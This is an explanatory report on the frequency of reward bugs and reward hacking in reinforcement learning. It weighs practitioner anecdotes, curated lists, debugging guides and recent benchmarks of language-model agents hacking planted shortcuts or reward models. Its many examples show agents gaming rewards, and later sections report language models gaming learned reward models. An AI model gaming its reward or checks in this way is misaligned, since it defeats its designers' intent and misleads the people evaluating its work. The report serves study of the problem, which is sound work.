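# How often reward bugs arise in reinforcement learning: what practitioners' accounts, surveys, audits and experiments show

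## What a reward bug is and what a rate of them would count

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Whatever the agent acts on, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a road, is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, the environment changes, and a rule supplied by the designer, called the reward function, returns a number called the reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the AI company's introduction to the field, calls the total reward the return. In the simplest case the return is the sum of rewards over the steps of an episode, one play from start to finish: R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. Many algorithms also multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later reward counts for less.

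The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to increase the expected return. The designer's purpose influences training only through the reward function.

A run is one training of one agent with a fixed reward function, algorithm, settings and seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the network's starting parameters and the actions the agent tries early on. Runs that differ only in seed can end differently. Irpan (2018), then a researcher at Google Brain, plotted ten such runs of a simple balancing task in his essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, and three of them failed. Researchers therefore run each setup with several seeds, and five was a common number to report when Irpan wrote.

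Some tasks come with a reward function. An Atari game has a score, and a researcher who wants a high score can use the points as the reward. In other tasks the designer has a task metric, a measure of what she wants, and has to write a reward function that stands in for it. A sparse reward, given only at the goal, is easy to write but often hard to learn from, because an agent that never reaches the goal never receives a signal. Designers therefore add reward for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent's reward in that case as the sum of a true reward and a shaping reward, and warns that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. The paper also describes how designers usually arrive at the final reward function, which it calls trial-and-error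 reward design. They train an agent, watch it, change the reward function, and repeat until the behaviour looks right.

### Bug, exploit and ordinary failure

A hypothetical robot illustrates the three cases that a count must distinguish. A designer wants a simulated robot to carry a parcel to a door ten metres away. The robot moves one metre per step, and an episode ends on delivery or after a hundred steps. The designer gives five points for delivery and, as shaping, one point for each step toward the door. She forgets to subtract a point for each step away from it.

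Her function has a reward bug from the moment she writes it, because walking straight to the door earns 10 + 5 = 15 points, while stepping forward and back for a hundred steps earns 50. The bug would still be there even if every agent she trained happened to walk to the door.

A reward exploit can occur only in a run. Suppose that in one run the agent learns to pace back and forth near its starting point, collecting 50 points per episode without ever delivering the parcel.

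The designer then repairs the reward function so that a step away from the door costs a point and pacing earns nothing. When she trains the robot again, its early random steps take it away from the door about as often as towards it, the policy settles on standing still, and the return stays at 0 although 15 was available. This is an ordinary training failure, because the reward is sound and the learning went wrong. Other common causes of such failures are bad settings, a coding error outside the reward function, or an unlucky random seed.

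The repair is an example of potential-based shaping. The extra reward equals the change in a score assigned to the agent's situation, here the negative of its distance to the door, so a path that ends where it began earns no extra reward in total. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, points out that shaping rewards of any other form can change which policy is best. Its example is the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where designers rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the track and the agent learned to circle through the same blocks without finishing the race.

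The pacing robot and the motionless robot look the same on the task metric, since neither delivers anything. To tell such cases apart, Knox and colleagues propose estimating the return of the undesirable behaviour, then changing the behaviour as little as possible to remove the fault and estimating the return again. If the undesirable behaviour has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. Delivery has a return of 15. Pacing has a return of 50, so the fault is in the reward function, whereas standing still has a return of 0, so the fault is in the learning. The method depends on somebody looking at the behaviour and thinking of the better alternative, and Knox and colleagues add that a subtle loophole, one that limits performance without ruining it, is harder to find by watching.

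Real cases can be hard to classify from the agent's behaviour alone. Irpan trained a simulated two-legged body called HalfCheetah, which was rewarded for its forward velocity, and in one run it ended up on its back and pushed itself along that way. Someone who saw only the video might well call this an exploit. Irpan attributes it to poor exploration: the agent discovered falling forward, then a flip, and from there it was easier to learn to move on its back than to get up and run. Anyone counting reward bugs has to judge whether each entry is one, usually with less information than the person who trained the agent.

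The word "bug" also needs a threshold. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the reward that the designer truly wants with the proxy that she writes down. They call the pair hackable if some two policies π and π′ exist that the two functions rank in opposite order:

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′),

where J is the expected return. Their illustration is a robot that may clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (true value 2). A proxy that pays for attic and bedroom passes, since no two choices of rooms come out in reversed order. It passes only as long as the robot acts without chance, though. Cleaning the attic every time earns 1 from this proxy and is worth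 1 to the owner; cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 and is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Once policies may act by chance, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies alike or one of them ranks all policies equal.

By that standard, nearly every reward function ever written has a bug, and we can know this without collecting data. Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative. The definitions count any reversed pair, whether or not training would ever arrive at it or the difference would matter to anyone. This report uses "reward bug" more narrowly, to mean that the function rewards something its author did not want.

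### From writing to listing

Outsiders learn of a reward exploit only after it has passed through a series of steps, and some cases drop out at each one. Different kinds of evidence come from different steps.

| What happens | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A designer writes a reward function | An experiment in which trained researchers wrote reward functions |
| The function has a reward bug | The same experiment; audits of published reward functions |
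| Training finds the bug in some run | Experiments and logs that counted exploited runs; reproducibility studies, for runs that failed for other reasons |
| Someone notices | Practitioners' essays, debugging guides, developer surveys |
| The designer fixes the bug, or reports it | Counts of reported faults |
| An editor selects the report | Curated lists |

Whether training finds a reward bug depends partly on the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses, so the number of exploits can rise even if the reward functions stay the same. Their collection also includes agents that exploited faults in a simulator, such as a walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A stricter definition of a reward bug could exclude those cases.

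A designer can miss a reward bug if she looks only at the reward curve. She will see the pacing robot's reward climb to 50 points and may take the run for her best. To notice the bug, somebody has to check the task metric or watch the robot's behaviour.

Researchers usually fix reward bugs in private. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they reviewed, and they suggest that trial and error had probably caught such loopholes before publication. An audit of published reward functions therefore covers only the versions that remained after tuning. One reason discarded attempts go unreported, according to Irpan, is that positive results are easier to make into a story than negative ones, even though researchers get negative results more often.

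A collection of striking cases includes only a few of those that occur. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples, and they called the behaviour common. They did not say how many runs, reward functions or projects these examples came from.

### Thirty runs, several rates

Even with complete records, the rate would depend on what one counts. Suppose the designer of the parcel robot tries six reward functions in succession, training five seeds on each for a total of thirty runs, and publishes the results of the sixth. The first function rewards only delivery. The second adds the faulty shaping, and four of its five runs end in pacing; in the fifth, the agent finds the door early and keeps going there. The third penalizes steps in the wrong direction, and the last three adjust the weights for speed and for bumping into things. Only the second function produces exploits.

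| Unit | Exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 of 30 | 13% |
| Reward functions | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Projects | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Published results | none | 0% |

All four figures are correct. A practitioner who says reward exploits turn up in every project and a reader of papers who has never seen one could both be describing this designer's work.

Exploits can also be counted as a share of failed runs. If twelve of the other twenty-six runs failed for ordinary reasons, that share is 4 of 16, or 25%. The figure for reward functions covers only the bug that was exploited in training. If an auditor finds that the fifth function also rewards something unwanted that no run reached, the share of functions with a reward bug doubles to 2 of 6, while the share with an exploit stays at 1 of 6.

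These numbers also depend on the designer's habits. If she had stopped after seeing the first robot pace, instead of running four more seeds on a function she knew was faulty, she would have logged 1 exploited run out of 26, or 4%. If she had trained only one seed per function, and the true chance of an exploit under the second function is four in five, she would have had a one in five chance of never seeing the pacing. She might then have kept the faulty shaping through to publication.

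Recent tests of language-model agents require the same choices, although they count attempts by finished models rather than training runs. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had judges decide whether each submitted solution relied on reward hacking. One model, Kimi K2.5, produced no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. Excluding those runs raises its rate of reward hacking to 46.8%. Researchers have to decide whether to include such runs in the denominator, and the same question arises for reinforcement-learning runs in which the agent never learns anything.

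The rate of hacking depends on the unit counted. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) has agents play several text games in a row, with detectable hacks built in. It counts the whole series, called a trajectory, as hacked if the agent triggers a hack in any game, on the grounds that hacking often emerges only after the agent has accumulated context. An agent that hacks one game in a series of ten would have a rate of 10% counted by game and 100% counted by trajectory.

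Curated lists do not allow this calculation, because they record reward bugs but not the total number of runs. If the parcel designer had told an editor about the pacing robot, the list would have gained one entry. It would not have included the other twenty-six runs, fourteen in which the robot delivered its parcel and twelve in which it failed for reasons unrelated to the reward.

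## What practitioners have written about how often rewards are exploited

Much of the early evidence on reward exploits consists of practitioners' anecdotes. Irpan gathered several in his 2018 essay. He was writing for people drawn to the field by its recent successes, and he warned them that he usually cites a paper for its failures and leaves out what went well. He also drew mainly on work from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, because he saw that work most. His examples are therefore not a representative sample, and he does not present them as one.

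Two of his cases come from papers that report an exploit but are mainly about something else. Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego block on another. The reward for lifting depended on the height of the block's bottom face, and in some attempts the policy learned to raise that face by tipping the block over instead of picking it up. A Salesforce team (Paulus and colleagues, 2017) used reinforcement learning to raise ROUGE, an automated score for text summaries. The resulting model had the highest ROUGE score of the team's models, but its summaries broke off mid-sentence, so the team chose a different model.

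### Irpan's three stories and two claims

Irpan had heard of three further cases from other researchers. In one, a coworker was training an agent to navigate a room. If the agent walked out of bounds, the episode ended without a penalty. Inside the room, penalties were plentiful and rewards hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once and finish with a total reward of 0.

A friend of his was training a simulated arm to reach for a point above a table. The friend had defined the point relative to the table but hadn't fixed the table in place. The policy learned to slam the table until it fell over, which moved the target next to the end of the arm.

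He heard a speaker describe training a simulated hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. At first the team rewarded only the depth of the nail, and the hand punched the nail in. They added a reward for picking up the hammer and trained again, and the hand picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

Irpan admits that these accounts are second-hand and that he saw no video of any of them. He believed them because he had had too many bad experiences with reinforcement learning to doubt them. He saw no need to speculate about superhuman machines that turn everything into paperclips when present-day examples "happen all the time". But he also writes that "Reward hacking is the exception." Poor local optima are much more common, he says, meaning that the agent settles on a behaviour that earns more than similar behaviours but less than some quite different one. Besides the cheetah on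 its back, he describes a two-segment arm that was supposed to reach for a target. Its random starting weights happened to push the joints close to full force, so it learned to spin, and getting out of the spin would have taken several exploratory steps in a row.

### Whether the claims conflict

Part of the apparent conflict comes from Irpan's definition. He takes "reward hacking" to mean a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended, and not all of his own stories fit. Suppose that in the room task reaching the goal gives 10, each bump into a wall subtracts 1, and an untrained agent bumps into walls twenty times before it finds anything. Leaving at once scores 0, which is better than the −20 from wandering but worse than the 10 from walking cleanly to the goal. Leaving is then a poor local optimum, not a hack in Irpan's sense, though the designer would still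 say that her reward function was flawed. Irpan gives no numbers for the story, so the real case may or may not have met his definition. The Lego block is similar, since a finished stack probably earned more than a tipped block. Someone who counts every run in which the agent gains from a flaw in the reward will find more exploits than Irpan does.

The claims also concern different quantities, so both can be true. "All the time" describes how often a practitioner comes across examples, while "the exception" compares reward hacking with other ways a run can go wrong.

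If a researcher writes fifty reward functions, and each independently has a 5% chance of being exploited in training, the chance that none is exploited is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. She therefore has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one exploit. A group of ten such researchers would have written five hundred reward functions.

| Share of reward functions exploited | Chance that one researcher (50 functions) has a story | Chance that a group of ten (500 functions) has one |
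|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 1% of reward functions were exploited, most researchers would have no exploit of their own to report, but almost every group of ten would have one. Irpan's three stories, from a coworker, a friend and a speaker, are consistent with that rate, but equally consistent with a rate of 20%. We can therefore infer very little about the share of reward functions that are exploited from the fact that everyone has seen or heard of an exploit.

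The table assumes that every reward function carries the same risk and that exploits occur independently, but real risks are uneven. If half of all researchers train agents on games with a fixed score and never encounter an exploit, while the other half encounter one in 10% of their reward functions, the average is still 5%, but only about half of all researchers will have encountered one.

Suppose researchers write 100 reward functions and train five seeds on each, for 500 runs. If agents exploit five of the functions on every seed, 25 runs end in an exploit. If 30% of the other 475 runs fail for ordinary reasons, as on Irpan's balancing task, that adds about 142 failures, and exploits make up 15% of all the runs that went wrong. A researcher could then truthfully call exploits the exception among failures and still have a new one to report every few months.

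The share of failures that come from reward exploits depends heavily on how well the learning algorithms work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, Tessler replied to Irpan two years later that researchers had since tackled most of the problems he raised, and listed methods that learn from less data and are better at escaping bad local optima. Suppose he was right and ordinary failures fell from 30% of runs to 5%. The same hundred reward functions would still produce 25 exploited runs but only about 24 ordinary failures, so exploits would make up about half of all failures. This assumes that better algorithms find no additional ways to exploit the rewards, which Krakovna and colleagues had reason to doubt. Irpan's description of reward exploitation as the "exception" therefore reflects the algorithms of 2018 as well as the reward functions.

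### The digital evolution collection

Researchers in the neighbouring field of digital evolution tried to document their stories more reliably. Their programs keep a population of candidate designs, copy them with random changes, and breed from the ones that score best. The score usually comes from a fitness function, which serves the same purpose as a reward function. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists and received 90 submissions. From these they chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, representing the work of more than fifty researchers. The accounts are first-hand, unlike Irpan's three, because they came from the people who did the experiments.

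The organisers asked for surprises of every kind, and many of the entries have nothing to do with reward bugs. The paper has 27 titled entries, some with more than one anecdote. Five concern misspecified fitness functions, which didn't measure what the researcher wanted, and six concern bugs in a simulator or in hardware. In the other sixteen, evolution found a legitimate solution that was better than anyone expected or that resembled something in nature. These proportions reflect what the organisers found interesting, so we can't use them to estimate how often reward bugs occur.

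The organisers' opinion on frequency is that a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". This compares the gap only with other surprises, leaving out experiments that went as planned or failed in unremarkable ways. They also call the phenomenon common knowledge among experienced researchers, which, judging by the table above, would be true even at quite low rates.

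Several of the stories contain more than one exploit, so there are more exploits than stories. Krcah, who bred simulated creatures to jump, first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most results were small jumpers, but occasionally evolution produced a tall tower that stood still. He then scored the distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest. Some creatures now did nearly ten times better, and when he watched them he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole that kicked off and fell over, swinging its foot into the air. Punch and his collaborators in physics searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their energy model, the algorithm broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The hammer story also has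 two successive reward functions and an exploit of each.

Exploits therefore seem to cluster in tasks where what is easy to measure is a poor proxy for what the designer wants. If so, the rate per project and the rate per reward function will differ more than they would if the risks were independent, because a few projects account for many of the exploits. I would not use the stories to estimate how strong this effect is, since a story with a second exploit is more likely to be among the 32 selected from 90 submissions.

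Irpan liked Atari games as a benchmark because the goal is to maximise the score, so researchers never have to worry about defining the reward. In one entry, a team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary method to train an agent on the Atari game Q\*bert. The agent found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blinked and its score rose rapidly without the game advancing. The exploit earned nearly a million points, compared with a previous best known score of around 24,000. Developers of a version of the game had not known about the fault. Whether this counts as a reward bug depends on whether the team wanted points or good play, but a ready-made score clearly does not rule out the problem.

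Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why most such cases are never published. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The surprising behaviour was usually irrelevant to the research or an obstacle to it. And by convention, which reviewers enforce, papers report only the final successful experiments. Irpan's complaint about unreported negative results is similar to the third reason, but it covers every kind of failure. Dull failures, such as a robot that stands still, are even less likely to be reported than exploits, which at least make amusing anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues note that such anecdotes circulate at conferences and provide comic relief in talks. Exploits are therefore probably over-represented among the failures that people hear about.

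### Other statements about frequency

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which predates Irpan's essay, describes the boat that circles for points in *Coast Runners*. The boat is one case from OpenAI's own new series of experiments with Universe, its software for training agents in games and other programs. OpenAI wrote that these experiments "sometimes" illustrate problems with reinforcement learning, but did not say how many games it had tried without trouble.

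Irpan was annoyed by the post when it came out, because he thought it was obvious that reinforcement learning does strange things when the reward is wrong. But when he wrote his own essay more than a year later, he found that the boat was still the most compelling video of a misspecified reward. He adds that the video has since appeared in several presentations. Krakovna and colleagues used the boat too. These repeated mentions all refer to the same exploit, so they count as one example.

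Baker and his co-authors at OpenAI, who trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator, made a stronger claim in 2019. They wrote that building environments is hard and that it is "quite often the case" that agents find an unintended way to exploit the environment or the physics engine. They were speaking from their own work, and their claim is about how often environments are exploited. As with the parcel designer's project, an environment counts even if only one run among many exploits it. The claim also includes faults in the simulator.

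In *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert describes how one case reached the public. His group had trained a simulated cheetah with carefully tuned settings and a method that learns a model of the environment, and the agent exploited the simulator. He posted about it on Twitter, the thread went viral, and the case ended up on DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples. Lambert says that researchers are proud when a computer solves a task by any means, and that the excitement can hide the problem. This case became known because it had a striking video and a large audience. Few people would have shared it if the same fault had produced a slightly faster but ordinary-looking gait.

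Publicity can also make a routine case look rare. In 2017 a group at Facebook trained two agents to negotiate in English over how to divide a set of items, and rewarded each agent only for the value of what it obtained. After long training against each other, the agents drifted into garbled text because the reward did not favour English. The group stopped that run and switched to a milder procedure. Newspapers then reported that Facebook had shut down robots that invented their own language. Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, said the result was neither important nor particularly surprising.

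Irpan (2024), who by then worked on an AI safety team, recalled that episode when he wrote about o1, a language model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. In his view, systems trained with reinforcement learning and search are "uniquely awful" in how readily they pick up a goal that nobody intended or exploit gaps in the measure that scores them. He estimated that a system trained mostly by supervised learning (imitating examples) would be 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned with human intentions than an equally capable one trained mostly by reinforcement learning and search, but he declined to estimate the absolute odds. His emphasis has changed since 2018, but he has not contradicted his earlier account, which compared kinds of failure rather than training methods.

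Willison reproduces a 2024 statement about reinforcement learning from human feedback by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Irpan's first essay quotes on failed seeds. In this method, the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people like. Karpathy says this training cannot run for too long because the language model "quickly learns" to game the reward model. If he is right, how often this sort of reward is exploited depends mainly on when the engineers stop training, and a count of finished models would miss most of the exploitation.

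| Speaker | Frequency as stated | What the statement counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2016 | "sometimes" | Experiments in games and other programs | First-hand |
| Irpan, 2018 | "all the time" | Examples that come to a practitioner's notice | Stories from others and cases from papers |
| Irpan, 2018 | "the exception" | Ways for a run to go wrong | His own judgement, with his own failed runs as examples |
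| Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | "likely the most common" | Surprises in digital evolution | The organisers' estimate, beside first-hand stories |
| Baker, 2019 | "quite often" | Environments built | First-hand |
| Karpathy, 2024 | "quickly" | Long training against a learned reward model | A general statement by a practitioner |

None of these speakers gives both a count of cases and the total it came from. Their wording in the table ranges from "sometimes" to "all the time", but they could all be describing the same underlying rate.

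### How far stories can fix a rate

A single well-documented case proves that a kind of exploit can happen. The digital evolution collection also shows that the problem isn't due to one careless group or one faulty simulator, because it has first-hand cases from many laboratories going back to the 1990s.

Stories could in principle also set a lower limit on the rate. Suppose a defined group of researchers had each written fifty reward functions, and 95% reported an exploit in their own work. If p is the rate per function, then (1 − p)⁵⁰ is about 5%, so p is about 6%. If the risk varied between functions, the average would have to be higher to reach 95%. Second-hand stories give a much lower limit. If Irpan had heard about the work of twenty colleagues who had each written fifty functions, his three stories would fit a rate of 3 in 1,000.

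We cannot get an upper limit on how often rewards are exploited from the essays and posts, because hardly anybody reports the reward functions that were not exploited. The only record of one such case is a parenthesis in Daumé's (2016) blog post *Whence your reward function?*. Daumé and his colleagues had invented a reward function called Latency-Bleu for simultaneous interpretation, where a system translates while the speaker is still talking. Six months later they realised there was a very simple way to game it. Their models had never found it, which Daumé says disappointed him.

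The six months are also informative, because Daumé's group were experts and the loophole was simple, but no strange behaviour drew their attention to it. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, commented under the post that writing rewards is difficult partly because people lack tools for debugging them. People will probably not notice bugs in their rewards that agents do not exploit, so practitioners' accounts will understate the number of reward bugs, even while they overstate the share of failures caused by exploits.

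EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, has published another kind of negative result. To study reward hacking in models that write code, its researchers deliberately used a checker with a weakness. The models learned to exploit it very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for hacks. The rate of hacking did not become high in any run that the group could feasibly study. These researchers were looking for reward hacking, so its absence was a result to report. A designer who creates a loophole by accident has no reason to write about it if the agent doesn't find it either.

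## What debugging guides tell people to check

People write debugging guides to save readers time, so the advice in them is indirect evidence of what goes wrong. If faulty rewards ruined most projects, we would expect much of that advice to be about rewards.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a talk called "The Nuts and Bolts of Deep RL Research" in August 2017, and an attendee published notes on it as *DeepRLHacks*. Achiam (2018) wrote *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* for newcomers who want to program the standard algorithms themselves. Rahtz (2018) described eight months spent reproducing a single paper in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, part of the documentation for Stable Baselines3, a library of ready-made algorithms, includes a short list of advice for people who build their own environments.

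### Failure without an error message

Achiam warns that "broken RL code almost always fails silently". The program runs without errors, and the only symptom is that the agent never learns the task. He says the cause is usually a wrong equation or data sent to the wrong place. Bouchoucha, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) likewise describe faults that produce unexpected behaviour but no error message.

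The Stable Baselines3 guide mentions one fault of this kind, a "broadcast mistake". Many algorithms train a network to predict returns by comparing a list of predictions with a list of targets and reducing the average squared difference. If the programmer stores one list as a column and the other as a row, the software keeps running but compares every prediction with every target. Suppose there are two situations, with true returns of 1 and 5. Perfect predictions now give differences of 0, 4, 4 and 0, for an average squared difference of 8. Predicting 3 in both situations gives a difference of 2 every time, for an average squared difference of 4. Training therefore pushes the network towards predicting 3 in both situations, which is useless, and the recorded error falls as it does so.

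An OpenAI exercise shows learners the lines of a faulty program that compute this kind of error, and asks whether any settings would have hidden the fault. A batch of one example would hide the mistake above, because there would be nothing to mix up.

Reinforcement learning is also difficult because the agent collects its own training data. An agent that starts badly gathers poor data and keeps learning from it, which the Stable Baselines3 documentation calls a vicious circle. A small early error can lead to complete failure. Nobody knows in advance how well a correct program would do on a new task, and even correct programs fail on some random seeds.

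### One symptom, several causes

Suppose the designer of the parcel robot has fixed her shaping, so that a delivery earns 15 points and pacing earns nothing. To save energy, she now subtracts two points for every step it walks. Walking ten steps to the door earns 15 − 20 = −5 and standing still earns 0, so the robot learns to stand still, which is the best policy under her new reward function. It would also stand still without the penalty if the learning code had a broadcasting bug, or if the code were correct but the seed unlucky. In all three cases she sees a motionless robot, a return of 0 and no error message.

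She can distinguish the reward bug from the other two causes without training an agent, by comparing returns as Knox and colleagues proposed. A scripted walk to the door totals −5 under the faulty reward function and 15 under the sound one. None of the four guides recommends this comparison. Schulman's closest advice, according to *DeepRLHacks*, is to watch a random policy act and to see whether you could control the system yourself from the agent's observations. Those tests show whether the agent could learn the task, but not whether the reward favours completing it.

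Other common checks can miss a reward bug. Suppose the designer means to subtract a point for each step the robot spends away from the door but types a plus sign. Pacing for 100 steps then earns 100 points. Stable Baselines3's *Using Custom Environments* offers a program that checks whether an environment follows the library's interface, but a reward with the wrong sign is still a valid number and can pass. The library's documentation also recommends evaluating the agent in a separate test environment and averaging the reward over 5 to 20 episodes. If the test environment uses the same reward function, the pacing robot will score well there too.

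Probe environments are tiny tasks with known answers that test the learning algorithm. For example, one might last a single step and always give a reward of 1, so a correct program must learn to predict 1. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, from the documentation of another library, AgileRL, provides a set of probes and refers readers to a blog post by Andy Jones for advice on finding the cause of a problem. If a program passes, its learning algorithm is less likely to be broken, and the fault is more likely to be in the environment or the reward. The probes use their own rewards, though, so they don't test the user's reward.

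### Rahtz's log

Rahtz was reproducing a method in which people judge an agent's behaviour and a second network learns from their judgements to predict the reward. His first training runs failed, and it took him a couple of months to find out why. He had forgotten to normalise the images that went into the reward predictor (rescale them to a standard range), and his code also normalised the rewards incorrectly. The predictor's accuracy had looked fine throughout, and it took him a long time to think of examining the predicted rewards themselves.

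He found the clue almost by accident, when giving the network the difference between successive video frames helped far more than he could explain in such a simple environment. The subtraction removes the background, which hinted that the fault lay in the normalisation. *DeepRLHacks* recommends the same subtraction, so a less curious programmer might have kept it and never found the fault.

It is hard to say whether to count this as a reward bug. A coding error gave the agent faulty rewards, but Rahtz does not report that they favoured any particular unwanted behaviour.

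Rahtz also tracked his hours. He had planned for three months, which he considered pessimistic, but took about eight. Getting the system to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. He spent about $850 on computing. Near the end he re-ran settings he had trusted, on a task where a dot moves to the centre of a square, and only one run in three succeeded.

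That success rate makes it hard to test a repair. Suppose a designer fixes a reward bug and her settings succeed a third of the time. A single run will fail two times out of three, and three runs will all fail with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. She may well discard a correct repair and keep changing a reward function that was already sound.

Rahtz sorts the hours by project stage, not by type of fault. His essay describes the normalisation errors, a mistake in a technique called dropout, a multithreading bug that he missed for several months, and the unreliable settings. None of these involves an agent exploiting its reward. But he warns people who design their own "easy" environment to consider whether the rewards convey the right information, which he says is "easy to mess up".

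He also kept a written record of his runs and the question each was meant to answer. Someone could estimate a base rate of reward bugs from records like that by sorting the runs by cause of failure. Such records can be very large. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings*, a post about training an AI to play the strategy game CodeCraft, mentions thousands of experiment runs.

### Counting the checks

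In the table below, a check is anything a guide's author asks the reader to inspect, test or set up in a certain way. A reward check concerns the design or coding of the reward, or warns that the reward can mislead. Logging the return doesn't count as a reward check, because the return also rises when the agent exploits a bug. Tips that mention changing the reward only to fix another problem don't count either.

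*DeepRLHacks* has 29 tips from Schulman, mostly about simple test problems, the size of updates, how random the policy's actions remain, and random seeds. Of the three about rewards, one is to keep rewards at a reasonable scale and look for outliers. Another is to simplify a reward that is hard to learn from, for example by basing a robot's reward on its distance to the target instead of giving it 1 for a hit. This is reward shaping, and the notes include no warning that it can create a reward bug.

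The remaining tip is to scale rewards but never shift them, because a shift "affects agent's will to live". Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, for up to a hundred steps. Staying up earns 100, and falling after five steps earns 5. Dividing every reward by ten gives 10 and 0.5, so staying up is still better. Subtracting 2 from every reward gives −100 and −5, and now the robot does best by falling over. In general, adding a constant b to every reward changes the expected return J of a policy to

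J′ = J + b · E[T],

where E[T] is the expected number of steps in an episode. If all policies have episodes of the same expected length, no shift can change which one is best. Otherwise the size of the shift matters. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward gives 50 for staying up and 2.5 for falling, so staying up is still better, whereas subtracting 2 reverses the order. Schulman's advice is about data processing, but it is also the one tip in the notes about changing what the reward asks for.

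Achiam recommends about twelve checks. He tells readers to compare the code with the equations and the settings with the paper, to search for bugs before adjusting settings, and to test in simple environments first and then in more than one environment. He also tells them to record returns, episode lengths, predicted returns, training errors and the amount of exploration, to watch videos of the agent, and to use several seeds. None of the checks is about the reward function. Watching videos could reveal an exploit, but he doesn't mention exploits.

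Rahtz describes about fifteen checks, counting those he wished he had made earlier. Twelve concern matters such as observations, seeds, memory use and the versions of standard environments. The other three concern the scale of the predicted rewards, whether the reward depends on the current action or only on earlier observations, and whether the rewards convey what the agent needs to solve the task.

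The older edition of Stable Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* gives four pieces of advice on custom environments: rescale the observations, rescale the actions, start with a shaped reward and a simplified problem, and try random actions. The current edition, which links to a video updated in early 2026, adds two more, on giving the agent enough information and on handling time limits. Elsewhere it adds a warning to check whether code wrapped around the environment has changed the rewards used in evaluation. Both editions say that designing an adequate reward function takes several iterations. That suggests first attempts are often inadequate, but a designer may revise a bug-free reward because it is too sparse to learn from.

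PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, an undated checklist for the TorchRL library, gives rewards much more attention. It has sixteen items and a separate section on rewards. Three of the items concern the size or noisiness of reward signals. Four bear on whether the reward asks for the right thing:

- Watch the agent, since learning curves will not reveal an exploit in a video game.
- Check whether the agent favours one component of the reward.
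- Beware of intermediate rewards that become worth more than the goal.
- Check whether a bonus for exploring pulls against the task.

For an agent that favours one component of its reward, PyTorch suggests multiplying the components instead of adding them. Suppose a robot gets one score from 0 to 1 for speed and another for smooth movement. Standing still scores 0 for speed and 1 for smoothness, a clumsy first attempt at running scores 0.3 and 0.2, and good running scores 0.9 and 0.8. Adding the scores gives 1, 0.5 and 1.7, so a robot that is learning to run must first give up reward. Multiplying them gives 0, 0.06 and 0.72, so the reward rises at each step.

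| Guide | Checks | Concerning the reward | Scale, coding or ease of learning | Asking for the right thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman's talk, from *DeepRLHacks* | 29 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Achiam | about 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rahtz | about 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Stable Baselines3, older edition | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stable Baselines3, current edition | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PyTorch | 16 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

In the first four rows, only 2 of about 60 checks are about whether the agent is rewarded for what the designer wants. Another reader might divide the essays into checks differently, but the share would stay small.

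### Why few checks need not mean few reward bugs

Achiam tells his readers that a failure is "usually" a bug in their code. He is right partly because they practise on standard tasks, such as balancing a pole, with reward functions that many people have already used. People who build their own environments must write their own rewards. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning in Python with Stable Baselines 3* is for them, and its author considers engineering the observations and rewards the hardest part of reinforcement learning. In *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, Mannor similarly argues that for most problems of interest, much of the mental effort goes into defining the problem and less into finding the best algorithm.

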